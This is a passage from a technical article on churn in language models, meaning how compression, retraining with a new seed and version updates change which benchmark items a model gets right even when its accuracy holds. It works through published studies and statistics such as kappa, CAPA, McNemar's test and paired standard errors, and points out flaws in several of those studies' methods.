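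How much more often do wrong answers have to change? The earlier formula for net losses from rewording applies here too, with p as the original score, λ as the share of right answers lost and γ as the share of wrong answers repaired. Losses equal gains when

λp = γ(1 − p)

At a score of 80%, losing 5% of the right answers lowers the score by 4 percentage points, and correcting 20% of the wrong answers raises it by the same amount. In general, a score p stays the same when γ, the fraction of wrong answers corrected, is p/(1 − p) times λ, the fraction of right answers lost. That ratio is 4 at a score of 80% and 19 at 95%.

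The published counts show how close real copies come to this:

| 4-bit copy | Original score | Right answers lost | Wrong answers repaired | Repairs needed for balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger decision model (Blagojevich and Sunderland) | 83.7% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| Reward model, 1 billion parameters (Shewale and colleagues) | 88.4% | 2.3% | 17.1% | 17.3% |
| Small decision model, unfamiliar questions (Khan and Tiwari) | 36.8% | 17.7% | 9.5% | 10.3% |
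| Llama 2 70B on MMLU (Dutta and colleagues) | 63.2% | 5.1% | 6.6% | 8.7% |
| Reward model, 0.6 billion parameters (Shewale and colleagues) | 87.5% | 10.1% | 27.2% | 71.2% |

In the first row, 436 losses and 430 gains produced a net change of only six questions out of 31,275. The second row had 60 losses and 59 gains. The third row has a score below 50%, so gains could nearly offset losses even if wrong answers changed at a lower rate than right ones.

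The formula for reversals suggests why near-balance is common when the rounding error is small. Such an error can reach only the items near a margin of zero, and close to that line there are usually about as many narrowly wrong answers as narrowly right ones. Take two-option questions and count m as positive when the model is right. Let g(m) be the density of items at margin m, and g′(0) its slope at zero. If the errors are small, equally large for every item and as likely to point one way as the other, then approximately

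churn ≈ 0.8 g(0)σ

fall in score ≈ g′(0)σ²/2

Halving the rounding error through better compression therefore halves the churn but cuts the fall in score to a quarter. Suppose an error of one unit causes 4% churn and lowers the score by one point. Then half a unit causes 2% churn and lowers the score by a quarter of a point, and a quarter of a unit causes 1% churn and lowers it by 0.06 points, which few benchmarks could detect.

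Real compressed models follow the formula only loosely. For the smallest reward model, churn was 1.8 times as high under one of the harshest 4-bit schemes as under the gentlest, and the fall in score was 2.6 times as large. The formula predicts a fall 3.2 times as large, but the errors introduced by compression may be too large for the approximation, and they may not be centred on zero.

### Why chance alone favours neither side

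Gains and losses balance exactly on average, regardless of margins, when the two configurations are independent draws from the same distribution. Examples are two reruns of the same test, two networks trained from different random seeds, and Rane's two copies of ResNet-50 if the image samples were drawn at random.

Call the two draws A and B. Since nothing but the label separates them, swapping the labels can't change any probability. For every item,

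P(A right, B wrong) = P(A wrong, B right)

The left side is the chance of a loss, and the right side is the chance of a gain. Summed over all items, expected losses equal expected gains. This holds at any score and any amount of churn. A simple rerun, where both chances are p(1 − p), is a special case.

In any one pair, losses and gains will still differ by chance. If n items switch independently, the difference between losses and gains has a standard deviation of √n. In the rerun by Kübler and colleagues, 331 items switched, so a difference of about 18 would have been ordinary, but the actual difference was five.

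This argument doesn't apply to an original and its compressed copy, because only the copy has the rounding error. Gains and losses therefore need not be equal, and losses often slightly outnumber gains. They did in all 24 comparisons that Shewale and colleagues report for their main family of reward models, though in the closest case only by 60 to 59. They also did in all eight compressed copies that Blagojevich and Sunderland tested on their full set of questions. One exception is the 8-bit Llama 3.1 above, which had 1,106 gains and 1,095 losses.

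### When losses and gains no longer balance

Gains no longer offset losses when compression damages a model severely. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, rounded the small model Qwen3 0.6B to progressively fewer bits. The 8-bit copy changed 5.0% of the original's answers and scored 49.5%, against the original's 49.6%. The 6-bit copy changed 15.8% of the 8-bit copy's answers and scored 49.8%. At 4 bits, half of the answers changed and accuracy fell to 36.8%. At 3 bits, accuracy was 24.6%, about what blind guessing would give. Starting from the 8-bit copy's 49.5%, guessing among four options would lose three quarters of the right answers and correct a quarter of the wrong ones, so losses would be about 37% of items and gains about 13%.

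Kübler and colleagues found a more extreme case in a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.3 70B, which had 9,383 losses and 1,380 gains. Its score fell from 57.2% to 17.7%. They suspect a bug in the serving software, because the copy did much better in a spot check with a different program. In damaged models, the margin is also a poorer guide to which items will change. In Rane's tests of ResNet-50, a changed image had a smaller margin than an unchanged one 90% to 97% of the time. For EfficientNet, which lost between 9 and 84 points of accuracy in conversion, the range was 63% to 84%.

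Gains and losses can't balance when a score is near either end of the scale, because a model with a perfect score can only lose items and one that solves nothing can only gain them. Gains are also limited at less extreme scores. An error with no preferred direction reverses the model's choice on a two-option question at most half of the time, even when the options are tied, so the expected gains from such errors can't exceed half of the wrong answers. The smallest reward model started with 372 wrong answers, which limits its expected gains to 186. Its harshest compression caused 265 losses, so its score was bound to fall.

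Gains and losses also fail to balance when someone picks the first configuration for its high score. Suppose a developer runs a model ten times on the 1,000-item benchmark described earlier, where it solves 200 items half of the time and the rest never switch. The best run will typically score about 11 items above average through luck on the uncertain items. Compared with that run, a new run of the same model would show about 55 losses and 45 gains, so the model would seem slightly worse although it had not changed. A developer who makes ten compressed copies and keeps the one with the best score faces the same problem in the next test.

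### Do the changes matter if accuracy holds?

Dutta and colleagues argued that a copy meant to replace a model should behave like the original, not just match its accuracy. They also looked for damage that might not show up in multiple-choice scores. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 two-part questions with free-form answers, and had GPT-4 rate the answers out of ten. The 16-bit Llama 2 70B scored 7.43, an 8-bit copy 7.06 and a 4-bit copy 7.02, although both copies were within one point of the original on MMLU. Asked to list only books published after 1980, the 4-bit copy included some from 1954.

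This evidence is weaker than it looks. Dutta and colleagues chose their ten printed examples from about thirty that showed similar problems, and they call this part of the evaluation subjective. The scores are also inconsistent. Llama 2 13B's score rose from 6.52 to 6.81 under the same 4-bit scheme that lowered the larger model's score. Dutta and colleagues attribute such rises to noise in GPT-4's ratings, but the same noise could explain part of the falls. The mildest 8-bit scheme changed only 0.3% of the 70B model's MMLU results, yet the model's MT-Bench score was 0.2 lower. The researchers describe flips as a warning sign that may or may not lead to visible harm, and accept that accuracy may be enough when the benchmark closely matches the task the model will be used for.

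Kübler and colleagues think developers should ask whether losses exceed gains, rather than how many items changed. Their best evidence is a pair of 8-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One had 8.7% churn and no loss of accuracy. The other, which rounded the model's stored record of the text it had read, had 9.0% churn and lost 0.8 points. A developer could not have used churn to identify the worse version. The two sides are answering different questions, though, because either version can cause problems for a customer whose software depends on particular answers.

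Some changed decisions have little effect in use. Shewale and colleagues took the 1-billion-parameter reward model and its 4-bit copy, the pair with 60 losses and 59 gains, and had both choose the best of 64 solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems. The two models chose different solutions to half of the problems, partly because many scores were tied, but the final answers differed for only 4.5% of the problems.

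A total score can also stay steady while one kind of error becomes more common. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) studied agents that sometimes try to use software tools that don't exist. After 4-bit quantization, the agents did this 1.3 to 2.0 times as often, nearly always in ways they already had before quantization.

Shewale and colleagues found the clearest harm from compression when wrong answers were written to deceive. They gave reward models 1,260 mathematics problems, each with one correct solution and three wrong but persuasive ones. Across four models with fewer than 8 billion parameters, copies compressed with coarse 4-bit rounding chose a wrong solution in 146 cases where the original had not, and the reverse happened in 54. A different 4-bit scheme had the opposite effect on a second family of models, with 13 choices changing for the worse and 41 for the better. A developer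 who uses a compressed model to judge other models' work therefore has to test that specific copy on misleading answers.

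## Replacing a model with its next version

Compression alters a finished model, but a new version usually comes from new training, where a random seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training data. If the old model were retrained with a different seed and nothing else changed, some of its answers would switch between right and wrong, and those switches are the baseline for judging an update.

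### The same training with another seed

Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, measured this baseline with five sizes of BERT, from Mini to Large. BERT is an early language model that developers train further for each task. For each size, they ran the general training ten times with different seeds, then ran the task training five times on each of the ten models, which gave 50 models per size. One of their tests was MNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

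In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) repeated only the task training of a similar model, RoBERTa-large, using five random seeds. Their tests included BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and WiC (whether a word means the same thing in two sentences).

| Model and test | Seeds that differed | Standard deviation of the score | Answers that differed between two models |
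|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | Task training | 0.2–0.3 points | 7.2–8.6% |
| BERT, MNLI | General training too | 0.2–0.3 points | 10.1–10.7% |
| RoBERTa-large, BoolQ | Task training | 0.2 points | 5.2% |
| RoBERTa-large, WiC | Task training | 2.8 points | 20.9% |

Models that generate text behave similarly. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes. Apart from two unstable runs, models of the same size had similar accuracy, but the agreement between their answers, measured by Cohen's κ (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was only about 0.5. On a four-option test where the models pick each option equally often, two models with a κ of 0.5 give different answers to 37.5% of the questions. The largest of these models had 410 million parameters, and the effect of the seed could be quite different in a frontier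 model.

When Zhong and colleagues compared one BERT Base with one BERT Large, Large got 7% of the items right that Base got wrong, and got 4.5% wrong that Base got right, so churn was 11.5%. But two copies of Base with different seeds gave different answers on 10.6% of items. That figure includes changes from one wrong answer to another, so it is not exactly comparable with the 11.5%. Comparing a single pair therefore can't show which items, if any, larger models are worse at.

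Zhong and colleagues compared Mini with Large across all the training runs. They combined the five task-trained models from each general training run, which left ten independent results per size. On 4.22% of items, Mini's success rate was at least 0.4 higher than Large's. To estimate how often this would happen by chance, they made two mixed groups, each with five Mini results and five Large ones. Both groups had the same expected success rate on every item, so any gap between them was due to chance. The first group's success rate was at least 0.4 higher than the second's on only 0.35% of items.

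Large is therefore truly worse on at least 3.9% of the items, although its total score is 10 points higher. Some of those items had wrong or debatable labels, but others were correctly labelled. For Base and Large, the same method gives at least 1.2%.

### The Reliable Change Index

Cacioli studied two updates of models that people use, from Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B and from Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen3 8B. The 2,000 items came from MMLU-Pro, 500 each from physics, law, psychology and economics. Every version attempted every item ten times at temperature 0.7.

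Cacioli identified which items had changed with the Reliable Change Index, which clinicians use to check whether a patient's improvement exceeds the questionnaire's measurement error. The calculation has five steps.

1. For each item and version, find p, the share of the ten attempts that were right.
2. Estimate the reliability r of these figures. Split the ten attempts at random into two sets of five, correlate the two sets of item scores, and adjust the result upward because ten attempts are steadier than five. The median over 1,000 splits was 0.973 for Llama 3 and 0.966 for Llama 3.1.
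3. Convert reliability into a measurement error for each version, where SD(p) is the standard deviation of p across items:

   SEM = SD(p) × √(1 − r)

   This gives 0.058 for Llama 3 and 0.062 for Llama 3.1.
4. Combine the two errors:

   S = √(SEM₁² + SEM₂²) = 0.085

5. Divide each item's change by S. If the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96, a range that normally distributed noise would leave 5% of the time, the change counts as reliable.

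For Llama, an item's p has to change by more than 1.96 × 0.085 = 0.167. For Qwen, the threshold is 0.107. Because p changes in steps of 0.1, an item has to gain or lose at least two correct answers out of ten to pass either threshold.

| | Llama 3 → 3.1 | Qwen2.5 → Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | 37.0% → 38.6% | 44.9% → 47.7% |
| Items reliably better | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Items reliably worse | 10.3% | 12.7% |
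| Reliable churn | 21.3% | 28.0% |
| Subject that lost ground | Physics | Law |

In physics, Llama 3.1 improved on 0.66 items for each one it got worse on. Qwen3's ratio in law was 0.80. Both models gained in the other three subjects. Among the items on which both families showed some variation, their changes correlated at 0.11.

### Problems with the index

The weak point is step 3, which gives every item the same error. An item's error depends on its solve probability p. The difference between two sets of ten attempts has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/10), which is zero for an item that a model always solves and 0.22 for one it solves half the time. Llama 3 got 906 of the 2,000 items wrong every time and 524 right every time, and these items lower the shared error to 0.085. At a solve probability of 0.5, a change should have to exceed 0.44 to count.

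The paper also gives two incompatible counts of changed items for Llama. The reported 21.3% corresponds to 426 items, but Cacioli also lists 321 items that improved and 270 that got worse, which total 591, or 29.6%. The larger count fits the stated threshold better, because 537 (56.4%) of the 952 items that were not always right or always wrong in both versions changed by at least 0.2. The smaller count may come from a stricter threshold that the paper does not mention.

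To check for noise, Cacioli shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and counted how many items seemed to improve each time. This test can't measure noise, because swapping an item's labels only reverses the direction of its change, turning a gain of 0.5 into a loss of 0.5. Every shuffle therefore has the same number of changed items, and the test can show only whether the changes mostly go in one direction.

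The published limits match this reading. If we toss a fair coin for each of 426 items, the 95th percentile is about 230 heads, and Cacioli's limit for Llama is 229. For Qwen's 560 items, both figures are 299. Llama's 321 gains and 270 losses are both above 229, so Cacioli concluded that both exceeded chance. But the limit came from 426 items and the counts from 591, and gains and losses can't both exceed half of their combined total.

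The control that Zhong and colleagues used would have worked here. Each mixed group would contain five attempts by the old version and five by the new one, so real differences between the versions would cancel out and any remaining difference between the groups would be due to chance.

The main finding holds under a stricter count. About 301 Llama items and 472 Qwen items moved by 0.4 or more. In the worst case, where all 952 variable Llama items had stayed at a solve probability of 0.5, chance would have moved about 110 that far. That means at least about 190 Llama items, nearly 10% of the benchmark, must really have changed. The same calculation for Qwen leaves about 400 items, or 20%. The subject results probably hold too, because noise adds about equally to gains and losses, which would push their ratios toward 1.

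The exact churn rates of 21% and 28% are much less certain. The study also didn't include retrained copies of the old models for comparison. Random sampling alone doesn't explain the changes it found, but some of them might have appeared if the developers had retrained the old models with a different seed.

Of the items flagged by single runs with random word choice switched off, 25% had not reliably changed. Cacioli also misstates this result, writing that single runs "falsely flagged 25% of unchanged items". They flagged about 5% of all unchanged items.

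Cacioli suggests that three attempts per item are enough, since reliability already reaches 0.90. But that reliability mostly reflects the easy distinction between items a model always solves and items it never solves. For an item with a solve probability of 0.5, the difference between two sets of three attempts has a standard error of 0.41, so only a jump from none right to all three right would be distinguishable from noise.

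### The GPT-4 dispute of 2023

The best-known claim that an update made a model worse concerns GPT-4. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions. They initially tested whether GPT-4 could recognise 500 prime numbers. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the share it labelled correctly fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June.

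Every number in that test was prime. A July 2023 essay, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, added 500 composite numbers with no small factors. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly every number prime, and the June version called nearly every number composite. On an equal mix of primes and composites, both versions would have scored about 50% while disagreeing on almost every item.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 random composite numbers. On the combined test, the March version scored 84.0% and the June version 51.1%. Random composites include many easy ones, such as even numbers, and the March version recognised those. The June version answered "composite" 98.7% of the time. It had also stopped following the instruction to reason step by step, and its replies averaged four characters, compared with 638 for the March version.

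The essay distinguishes a model's capabilities from its behaviour, meaning how it responds to a particular prompt. On programming problems, for example, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version, because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. When Chen and colleagues removed the marks, the June version scored 70% and the March version still scored 52%. The update had improved the code but broken any software that ran the replies directly.

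Formatting can't so easily explain the changes on a US medical licensing exam. GPT-4's score fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, and 12.2% of its answers changed. GPT-3.5's score fell by only 0.8 points, but 27.9% of its answers changed. Some of those changes may have been from one wrong answer to another, so GPT-3.5's churn was at most 27.9%.

Chen and colleagues did rerun GPT-3.5 on a different task, an opinion survey. Two runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8% of questions and two runs of the June version on 7.0%, while the two versions disagreed with each other on 27%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls these reruns the closest published counterpart to its own noise test. It also describes a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name in OpenAI's API. The balance between harmful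 and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A provider can point such a name at a new version without telling the customer, who may then compare two models without knowing it.

### Recent models

Newer models also fail some questions that their predecessors answered correctly, as Xu and Wu found when they compared GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Their evidence is stronger than Cacioli's because they made more attempts per question and used a stricter rule.

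Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, tested successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama on grading, from 0 to 3, how relevant a passage is to a search query. They kept the prompt fixed and counted a grade as right if it matched a human's. With a prompt that asks for the grade directly, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was right more often than version 3.1, but it misgraded 5.7% of the passages that 3.1 had graded correctly.

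The effect of an update also depended on the prompt. With the direct prompt, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut the share of right grades on one dataset from 55.8% to 35.6%, so at least 20.2% of items went from right to wrong. With a second prompt, which has the model check the passage against a list of questions, the same replacement raised the share from 39.0% to 45.1%.

Yu and colleagues reran the Gemini Flash models three times at temperature 0, and the total varied by less than 0.1 points. If items vary independently, a total this steady limits churn, though it doesn't rule it out. On a test of 10,000 items, a standard deviation of 0.1 points would correspond to a noise floor of about 2%, so rerun noise is probably a small part of the losses. The human grades are a bigger source of uncertainty. Newer models often lost items because they read the relevance criteria more strictly,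 and some of those stricter grades may be defensible.

### Does only the average matter?

If the new version gains more items than it loses, a developer can reasonably call it better. The benchmark questions matter only as a sample of the work a model might do, and for a company that handles a constant stream of new requests, average accuracy determines how many the model gets right. On this view, churn has little practical importance.

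The argument holds only if one success is as good as another. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, reject that assumption for knowledge, because remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting another. In nearly 30 cases, they compared a model before and after further training and counted gains and losses separately. Losses were mostly low to moderate but were larger on questions about culture and general knowledge. Gains were largely in mathematics and logic. A customer who uses a model for general knowledge would learn little from the combined average.

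(Harmon and colleagues also subtracted the losses that lucky guesses would produce, but their correction is probably too small. Suppose an unchanged model scores 80% on a four-option test and guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer. Rerunning it would produce losses on about 5% of items. The formula subtracts only 1.3%, because it treats a question that the model guessed before as no harder than average afterwards.)

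The average can also mislead because customers keep using a model for the tasks it does well and give up on the rest. Their tasks therefore come mostly from the items that the old version solved, and on those the new version can only match the old one or do worse.

In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 1 and Llama 2 for HellaSwag. The score rose from 72.74% to 72.91% with the update, but Llama 2 failed 14% of the items that Llama 1 had solved (10.27% of all items). A customer with 20 similar tasks that Llama 1 solved should expect Llama 2 to fail about three of them. If the tasks fail independently, the chance that Llama 2 still solves all 20 is about 5%.

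Even a change from one wrong answer to another can cause trouble. Echterhoff and colleagues measured these changes too, because users develop ways of coping with a model's familiar mistakes. The essay on GPT-4 makes a similar argument about prompts. Users work hard to find a prompt that suits their task, and it doesn't help them much if the model can still do the task with a different one.

The relevant average is the one over the customer's own tasks. A broad benchmark may be a fair substitute if requests are varied, but a customer with a fixed set of tasks has to run them on both versions, with enough attempts to separate a real loss from noise.

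### Keeping what the old version could do

Developers can also try to prevent losses. Echterhoff and colleagues' method, MUSCLE, is for companies that take a general model and train a small add-on, called an adapter, for each task. These companies have to train new adapters when the general model changes, and MUSCLE adds a further round of training. For each token in the training text, the program checks whether the new adapter predicts the right one. Training pulls the adapter's probabilities toward those of the new model if the prediction is right, and toward those of the old model if it is wrong, because the old model may have predicted that token correctly.

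For the Llama update on HellaSwag, this cut losses by 40.6%, from 10.27% to 6.10% of items, and raised the score to 79.53%. The higher score meant that the new model made 24% fewer errors. If losses had fallen in the same proportion, they would have dropped to about 7.8%, which accounts for about 60% of the reduction. The rest reflects closer agreement with the old model.

It isn't clear why the score rose so much. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that the adapter combines knowledge from the two models. But all six training variants they compared on another test use the old model, so the comparison doesn't show what extra training alone would have achieved. They also didn't measure how many losses a different training seed would have caused.

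MUSCLE did little when the new model was much better than the old one. For the update from Microsoft's Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, which raised the HellaSwag score by eight points, MUSCLE slightly increased losses, from 3.09% to 3.33%. Phi 1 solved 3.4% of GSM8K's word problems and Phi 1.5 solved 30.0%. Using MUSCLE to make Phi 1.5 behave more like Phi 1 lowered its score to 27.0% and removed almost none of the losses.

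Another approach is to keep the old version running and send it the requests that the new one seems likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tested several signals for recognising these requests on six updates of open models, including both of Cacioli's pairs. The old model's confidence helped on multiple-choice questions. In the five updates between models of similar ability, the old model was less confident about the lost item in 74% to 84% of pairs of one lost and one kept item from MMLU-Pro. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the range was 44% to 64%, not much better than chance.

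Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This clearly helped in only one of the three cases they highlight, the update from Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 on HumanEval. There the best signal caught 29.4% of the losses and raised the score by 1.8 points. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so rerouting repaired about five losses and gave up two correct answers. Sheng and Lu picked the signal after seeing the results, so a customer who had to choose one in advance would probably do worse.

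## Statistics that report agreement item by item

A tester who has marks for the same items from two runs can summarise their agreement in several ways, some of which can support opposite conclusions from the same data. In the example used for all of them here, an old and a new version of a model each score 80% on a 1,000-item benchmark. The new version solves 60 items that the old one failed (gains) and fails 60 that the old one solved (losses). Both versions solve 740 items and both fail 140.

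Churn is 120/1,000, or 12%, so a user who relies on items like these should expect about one result in eight to change. The figure isn't adjusted for how much churn the scores allowed, so low churn is expected on a nearly solved benchmark.

### Correcting for chance

Two unrelated runs that each score 80% will still agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of items. Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to compare human raters, removes this chance agreement:

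κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, κ is (0.88 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.625. A value of 1 means identical marks, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than that.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, applied kappa to whether each answer was right or wrong and called the result error consistency. They wanted to know whether image classifiers and people recognise objects in similar ways, which accuracy alone can't show. On three kinds of altered images, the classifiers agreed with one another more than people did. On two of the three, agreement between classifiers and people was close to zero.

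*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ by supposing that the second run copies the first run's mark on some items and draws the rest at random with the same success rate. If the totals are equal, κ is the share of copied marks. The example therefore looks like a run that copied 62.5% of its marks and drew the rest at random.

With equal totals p, the formula reduces to κ = 1 − churn/[2p(1 − p)]. The same churn can then give very different values:

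| Score in both runs | Churn | Churn if unrelated | κ | 95% interval for κ, 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6% | 9.5% | 0.37 | 0.24 to 0.49 |
| 80% | 12% | 32% | 0.625 | 0.56 to 0.69 |
| 50% | 6% | 50% | 0.88 | 0.85 to 0.91 |

The first case has half the churn of the second but a much lower κ, because its runs have 50 errors each and share only 20. Churn is more useful to a user who wants to know how many results will change, and κ to a researcher who wants to know whether two models fail on the same items.

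The table also shows that κ becomes less precise as scores approach 100%. Geirhos and colleagues warn that Cohen's original formula for the error in κ is wrong, although many publications still use it. Klein and colleagues recommend a bootstrap, which recomputes κ on many random samples of N items, drawn from the benchmark with repeats allowed, and takes the middle 95% of the values as the interval. With 400 items and a true κ of 0.5, the interval is about 0.2 wide. Klein and colleagues applied the method to two influential benchmarks that compare vision models with people and found that many published differences between models were not statistically significant.

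Kappa is hardest to interpret when the totals differ. Suppose an update keeps all 800 of the old version's correct answers and adds 100 more. κ is then only 0.615, slightly below the value for the update with 60 losses. If only one run is perfect, κ is 0 whatever the other run scored.

### Comparing the wrong answers too

Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even if they are different answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA that counts them as agreement only if they match. For multiple-choice questions with m options, the chance agreement becomes

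pA pB + (1 − pA)(1 − pB)/(m − 1)

because two unrelated wrong answers will coincide only one time in m − 1. Suppose the example's questions have four options and the versions chose different wrong options on 50 of the 140 items that both failed. The answers then agree on 83% of items, chance agreement is 65.3%, and CAPA is 0.51. If all 140 wrong answers had matched, it would have been 0.65.

CAPA can also use the probabilities that a model gives to each option, in which case observed agreement is the chance that one answer drawn from each model would match. Goel and colleagues motivate this with two pairs of models. In the first pair, one model gives two options 49% and 51% and the other gives them 51% and 49%, so their top answers differ although the models are nearly identical. In the second pair, one model gives 99% and 1% and the other gives 51% and 49%, so their top answers match although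 the models are far apart. But observed agreement is 0.500 for the first pair and 0.510 for the second, so this version hardly separates the pairs. A model that splits 51% to 49% has an agreement of only 0.500 with itself, so anyone using this version of CAPA to check an update has to compare the result with the old model's agreement with itself, not with 1.

Goel and colleagues focused on models that supervise other models more than on updates. Nine judges gave higher scores to those of 39 models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. The mistakes of more capable models were also more alike, which would make a judge more likely to miss the errors of the model it checks.

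### McNemar's test

McNemar's test compares gains with losses. It ignores every item whose mark stayed the same and treats each switched item as a coin toss that could have gone either way:

z = (c − b) / √(b + c)

A value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. When few items switched, an exact binomial calculation should replace the formula.

With 60 gains and 60 losses, z is 0 and the p-value is 1. The result would be the same with one gain and one loss, or with 200 of each, the most possible when both scores are 80%. The test is useful for checking whether the total score has really changed. Kübler and colleagues tested two compressed copies of Llama 3.1 8B, for which z is 0.2 (8-bit) and −7.8 (4-bit). These values match the conclusion that only the 4-bit copy lost accuracy.

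McNemar's test is unsuited to checking whether behaviour stayed the same, but Raganato, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025) used it for that in *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models*. They gave 24 models 108 yes-or-no logic questions about geometric figures, in four versions. The second version added facts such as the number of sides of a triangle, the third replaced the names of figures with invented words such as "marmal", and the fourth negated the question so that the right answer flipped. They set aside the pairs of versions on which a model's scores already differed significantly and ran the test on the rest. Every p-value was above 0.1, and they concluded that the models' behaviour was mostly invariable.

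The paper points out that two models can each score 50% without sharing a single answer. That is a good reason to look beyond accuracy, but McNemar's test doesn't detect this kind of disagreement. With 108 questions, complete disagreement at 50% means 54 gains and 54 losses, so z is 0 and the models would count as invariable.

The test can even make a less stable model look more stable. The same difference in scores becomes less significant as more results switch, and here a lack of significance would count as evidence of stability. Llama 3 8B averaged 56.8% on the first version of the questions and 67.0% on the fourth, a net change of 11 questions, which the study doesn't list among its significant differences. If only 11 results had switched, all in the same direction, the p-value would have been 0.001. For the same net change to give a p-value above 0.1, around 40 of the 108 results must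 have switched. (The published scores average three runs, so the counts in any single run may differ.)

A sound test of stability assumes that churn is too high unless the data show otherwise. The tester fixes the largest acceptable churn in advance, then claims stability only if the upper end of the confidence interval falls below it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses equivalence tests of this kind, taken from a 2026 method by Kaplan with preset limits. A set of 108 questions is very small for such a test. If the limit were 5% churn, a single switched result would put the upper end of the 95% interval at 5.05%, slightly too high to claim stability.

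### The error in a difference between two totals

Churn also determines how precisely a benchmark can measure an improvement. Give each item +1 for a gain, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the score difference, (c − b)/N. Their squares add up to b + c, so their variance is

(b + c)/N − [(c − b)/N]²

Dividing by N and taking the square root gives the paired standard error of the difference:

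SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

In the example, the SE is √120/1,000, or 1.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±2.1 points around zero. With 10 gains and 10 losses, the SE would be 0.45 points. The score difference is the same for both updates, but only the first result is compatible with a real rise or fall of two points.

The same calculation applies when the scores do differ. A rise of 1.5 points on 1,000 items is significant only if fewer than about 59 items switched.

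Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied the general form of this analysis, which also handles partial credit, to language model benchmarks. The usual shortcut calculates a standard error for each score separately and combines the two, which gives 1.8 points for two scores of 80%. This ignores that both versions answered the same questions. When the totals are equal, the paired standard error is √(1 − κ) times the unpaired one, so the more two runs agree, the more precision pairing adds without extra testing. Miller recommends publishing the difference, its paired standard error, a confidence interval and the correlation between the two sets of marks.

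He also gives a formula for how long a benchmark has to be. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% level, with one attempt per item, it is approximately

N = 7.85 × churn / δ²

To detect a one-point difference at 12% churn, a tester needs about 9,400 items. At 2% churn, 1,600 are enough.

These formulas assume that items are independent and fairly numerous. Answers to questions about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together, and when Miller allowed for this on the reading test DROP, the standard error tripled. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object to normal-curve error bars on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items, where the bars are usually far too narrow. The number of items that switch between right and wrong matters even more than the total number of items. If a test of 100 items has seven gains and one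 loss, the paired standard error gives a p-value of 0.03, but the exact version of McNemar's test gives 0.07.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired test to more than two models. *evalci* (2026), a software library, runs every pairwise comparison and corrects for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, someone who compares enough models will find a "significant" difference by chance. Other sources of error can still be large. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Messing found in 2026 that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines were 40% to 60% too small.

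### Subtracting the noise floor

None of the statistics so far can separate a real change from the noise floor, because each uses one run per version. Suppose the tester runs both versions again and 80 results differ between each version's two runs. The noise floor is then 8%, and excess churn, the part that reruns don't explain, is 12 − 8 = 4 points. As the earlier decomposition showed, this equals the mean squared change in solve probability, so the typical change is √0.04 = 0.2. The result would be the same if every item had moved by 0.2 or if only 40 items had changed, each from always solved to never solved or back.

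With two runs of each version, there is a direct way to count it. Let R be the number of items that one version solved twice and the other failed twice. Let S be the number on which each version succeeded once and failed once. Then

excess churn = (R − S/2) / N

An item with solve probabilities p and q adds p²(1 − q)² + (1 − p)²q² to the expected value of R and 4p(1 − p)q(1 − q) to that of S. The first amount minus half the second equals (p − q)². If R is 55 and S is 30, excess churn is 4.0%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.5% to 5.5%.

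Blagojevich and Sunderland compute intervals for excess churn by resampling items, using the same resampled items for both the compression and the restart comparison. For an 8-bit copy of their smaller model, compression changed 1.92 percentage points more decisions than restarting that copy did, with an interval of 1.33 to 2.50. They also suggest reporting the ratio of the effect to the noise floor, but warn that the denominator should be named. For the same copy, compression changed 10 times as many decisions as the copy's own restart did, but only 2.5 times as many as the noisiest restart of any copy. The ratio is undefined if the restart changes no decisions.

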